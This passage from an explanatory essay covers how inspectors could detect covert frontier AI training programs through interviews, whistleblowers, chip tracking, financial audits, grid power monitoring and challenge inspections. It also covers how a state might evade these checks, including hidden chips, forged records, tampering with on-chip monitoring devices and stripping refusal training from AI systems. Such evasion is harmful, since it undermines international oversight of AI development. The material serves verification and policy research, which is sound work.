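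The permanent staff can be very small. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times as large as R1's, spread over 130 hidden sites. It estimates that keeping the equipment running would take at least one or two people full-time, and adds that electricians, internet providers and facilities workers might also notice something unusual. Support staff are therefore a strong signal of a program that needs a new power plant, but a much weaker signal of one that can fit into an existing building.

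### What secrecy costs the program

Secrecy also makes a program harder to staff. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, although this is speculative and depends on how credible the enforcement is. Most of that drop would come from companies and individuals who obey the law. A government that has decided to cheat is not deterred in the same way, but fewer people would be willing to work for it.

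People who refuse to join a program can also report it. If one candidate in three accepts, recruiting a team of 12 requires approaching 36 people, and the 24 who refuse will know about the attempt. If each of them has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 71 percent, far higher than the chance that someone on the team does. Scher's proposal for sting operations would add to the risk, because a recruiter could not be sure that a willing candidate was genuine. Governments avoid some of this risk by assigning people who already do secret work for them, but a military laboratory might not employ anyone who has trained a large model.

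Secrecy also slows the work, because people who can't talk freely to one another repeat mistakes. Followers probably suffer less from this than discoverers do, because much of what they need is already public and they can read it without telling anyone.

The need for tacit knowledge would help the inspectors. If an inexperienced covert team needs help from people who have done the work before, as the TEA laser laboratories did, it has to approach someone who is probably on the list. Interviewers could ask listed people whether anyone had contacted them for help, and so learn about unlisted people. Intelligence services could also question researchers' friends and colleagues, and a single defector could name a whole team. If published code and AI agents make such help unnecessary, the inspectors lose this advantage.

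### Combining people, chips and money

None of these researchers would rely on personnel monitoring alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective and note that these methods can check many kinds of claims. To find computing power, they would track chips from the factory onward rather than search for secret data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips.

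Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that inspectors can track every new chip however small the forbidden project is, but that finding chips that are already hidden gets much harder as the project shrinks. They estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them, and that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. A program that needs 1,000 chips would need only 0.1% of that million. *Additional research for Plan A* also expresses great uncertainty about covert projects.

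Financial records have the same limitation. Scher suggests using them to spot chip rentals and hiring. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so a thousand would cost around $31 million. That would stand out in a small company's accounts but not in a large state's military budget. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats financial audits as a supplement because a state can forge documents, though forgery would involve more people who could reveal the program.

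The methods are more useful together. A rumor about a dozen programmers is hard to check, and so is a gap of 1,000 chips in the sales records. If the rumor is about a particular building and a supplier's records show that the chips went to the same town, inspectors have a good reason to use one of their 20 challenge inspections.

Without a tip, inspectors would have little idea where to look. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that they would normally need fewer than 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. But they might miss a run of 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the size of R1's.

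Monitoring personnel also protects the technical checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes monitoring devices built into chips or attached to them, and notes that a state would need accomplices to defeat them. Someone would have to find the weakness, tamper with the hardware or alter a chip's design, and several people normally have to approve a design change. The devices need years of development, but governments could start interviewing people and protecting whistleblowers almost immediately.

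One of the checks Scher values most works better against discoverers than against followers. Inspectors would review the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods, which would be evidence of secret research. A follower that used only published methods would pass this check, so inspectors would have to catch it by the size of its run or by its undeclared chips.

Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects, and that secret data centers would be the hardest problem. While people still do the research, a program needs both experts and chips, and inspectors can look for either. Scher says that once AI can do the research, a program needs only chips.

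Even then, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects some people to remain involved, such as leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centers. It also suggests requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that training from its own copies, but whoever removed it would be another person who knew about the program.
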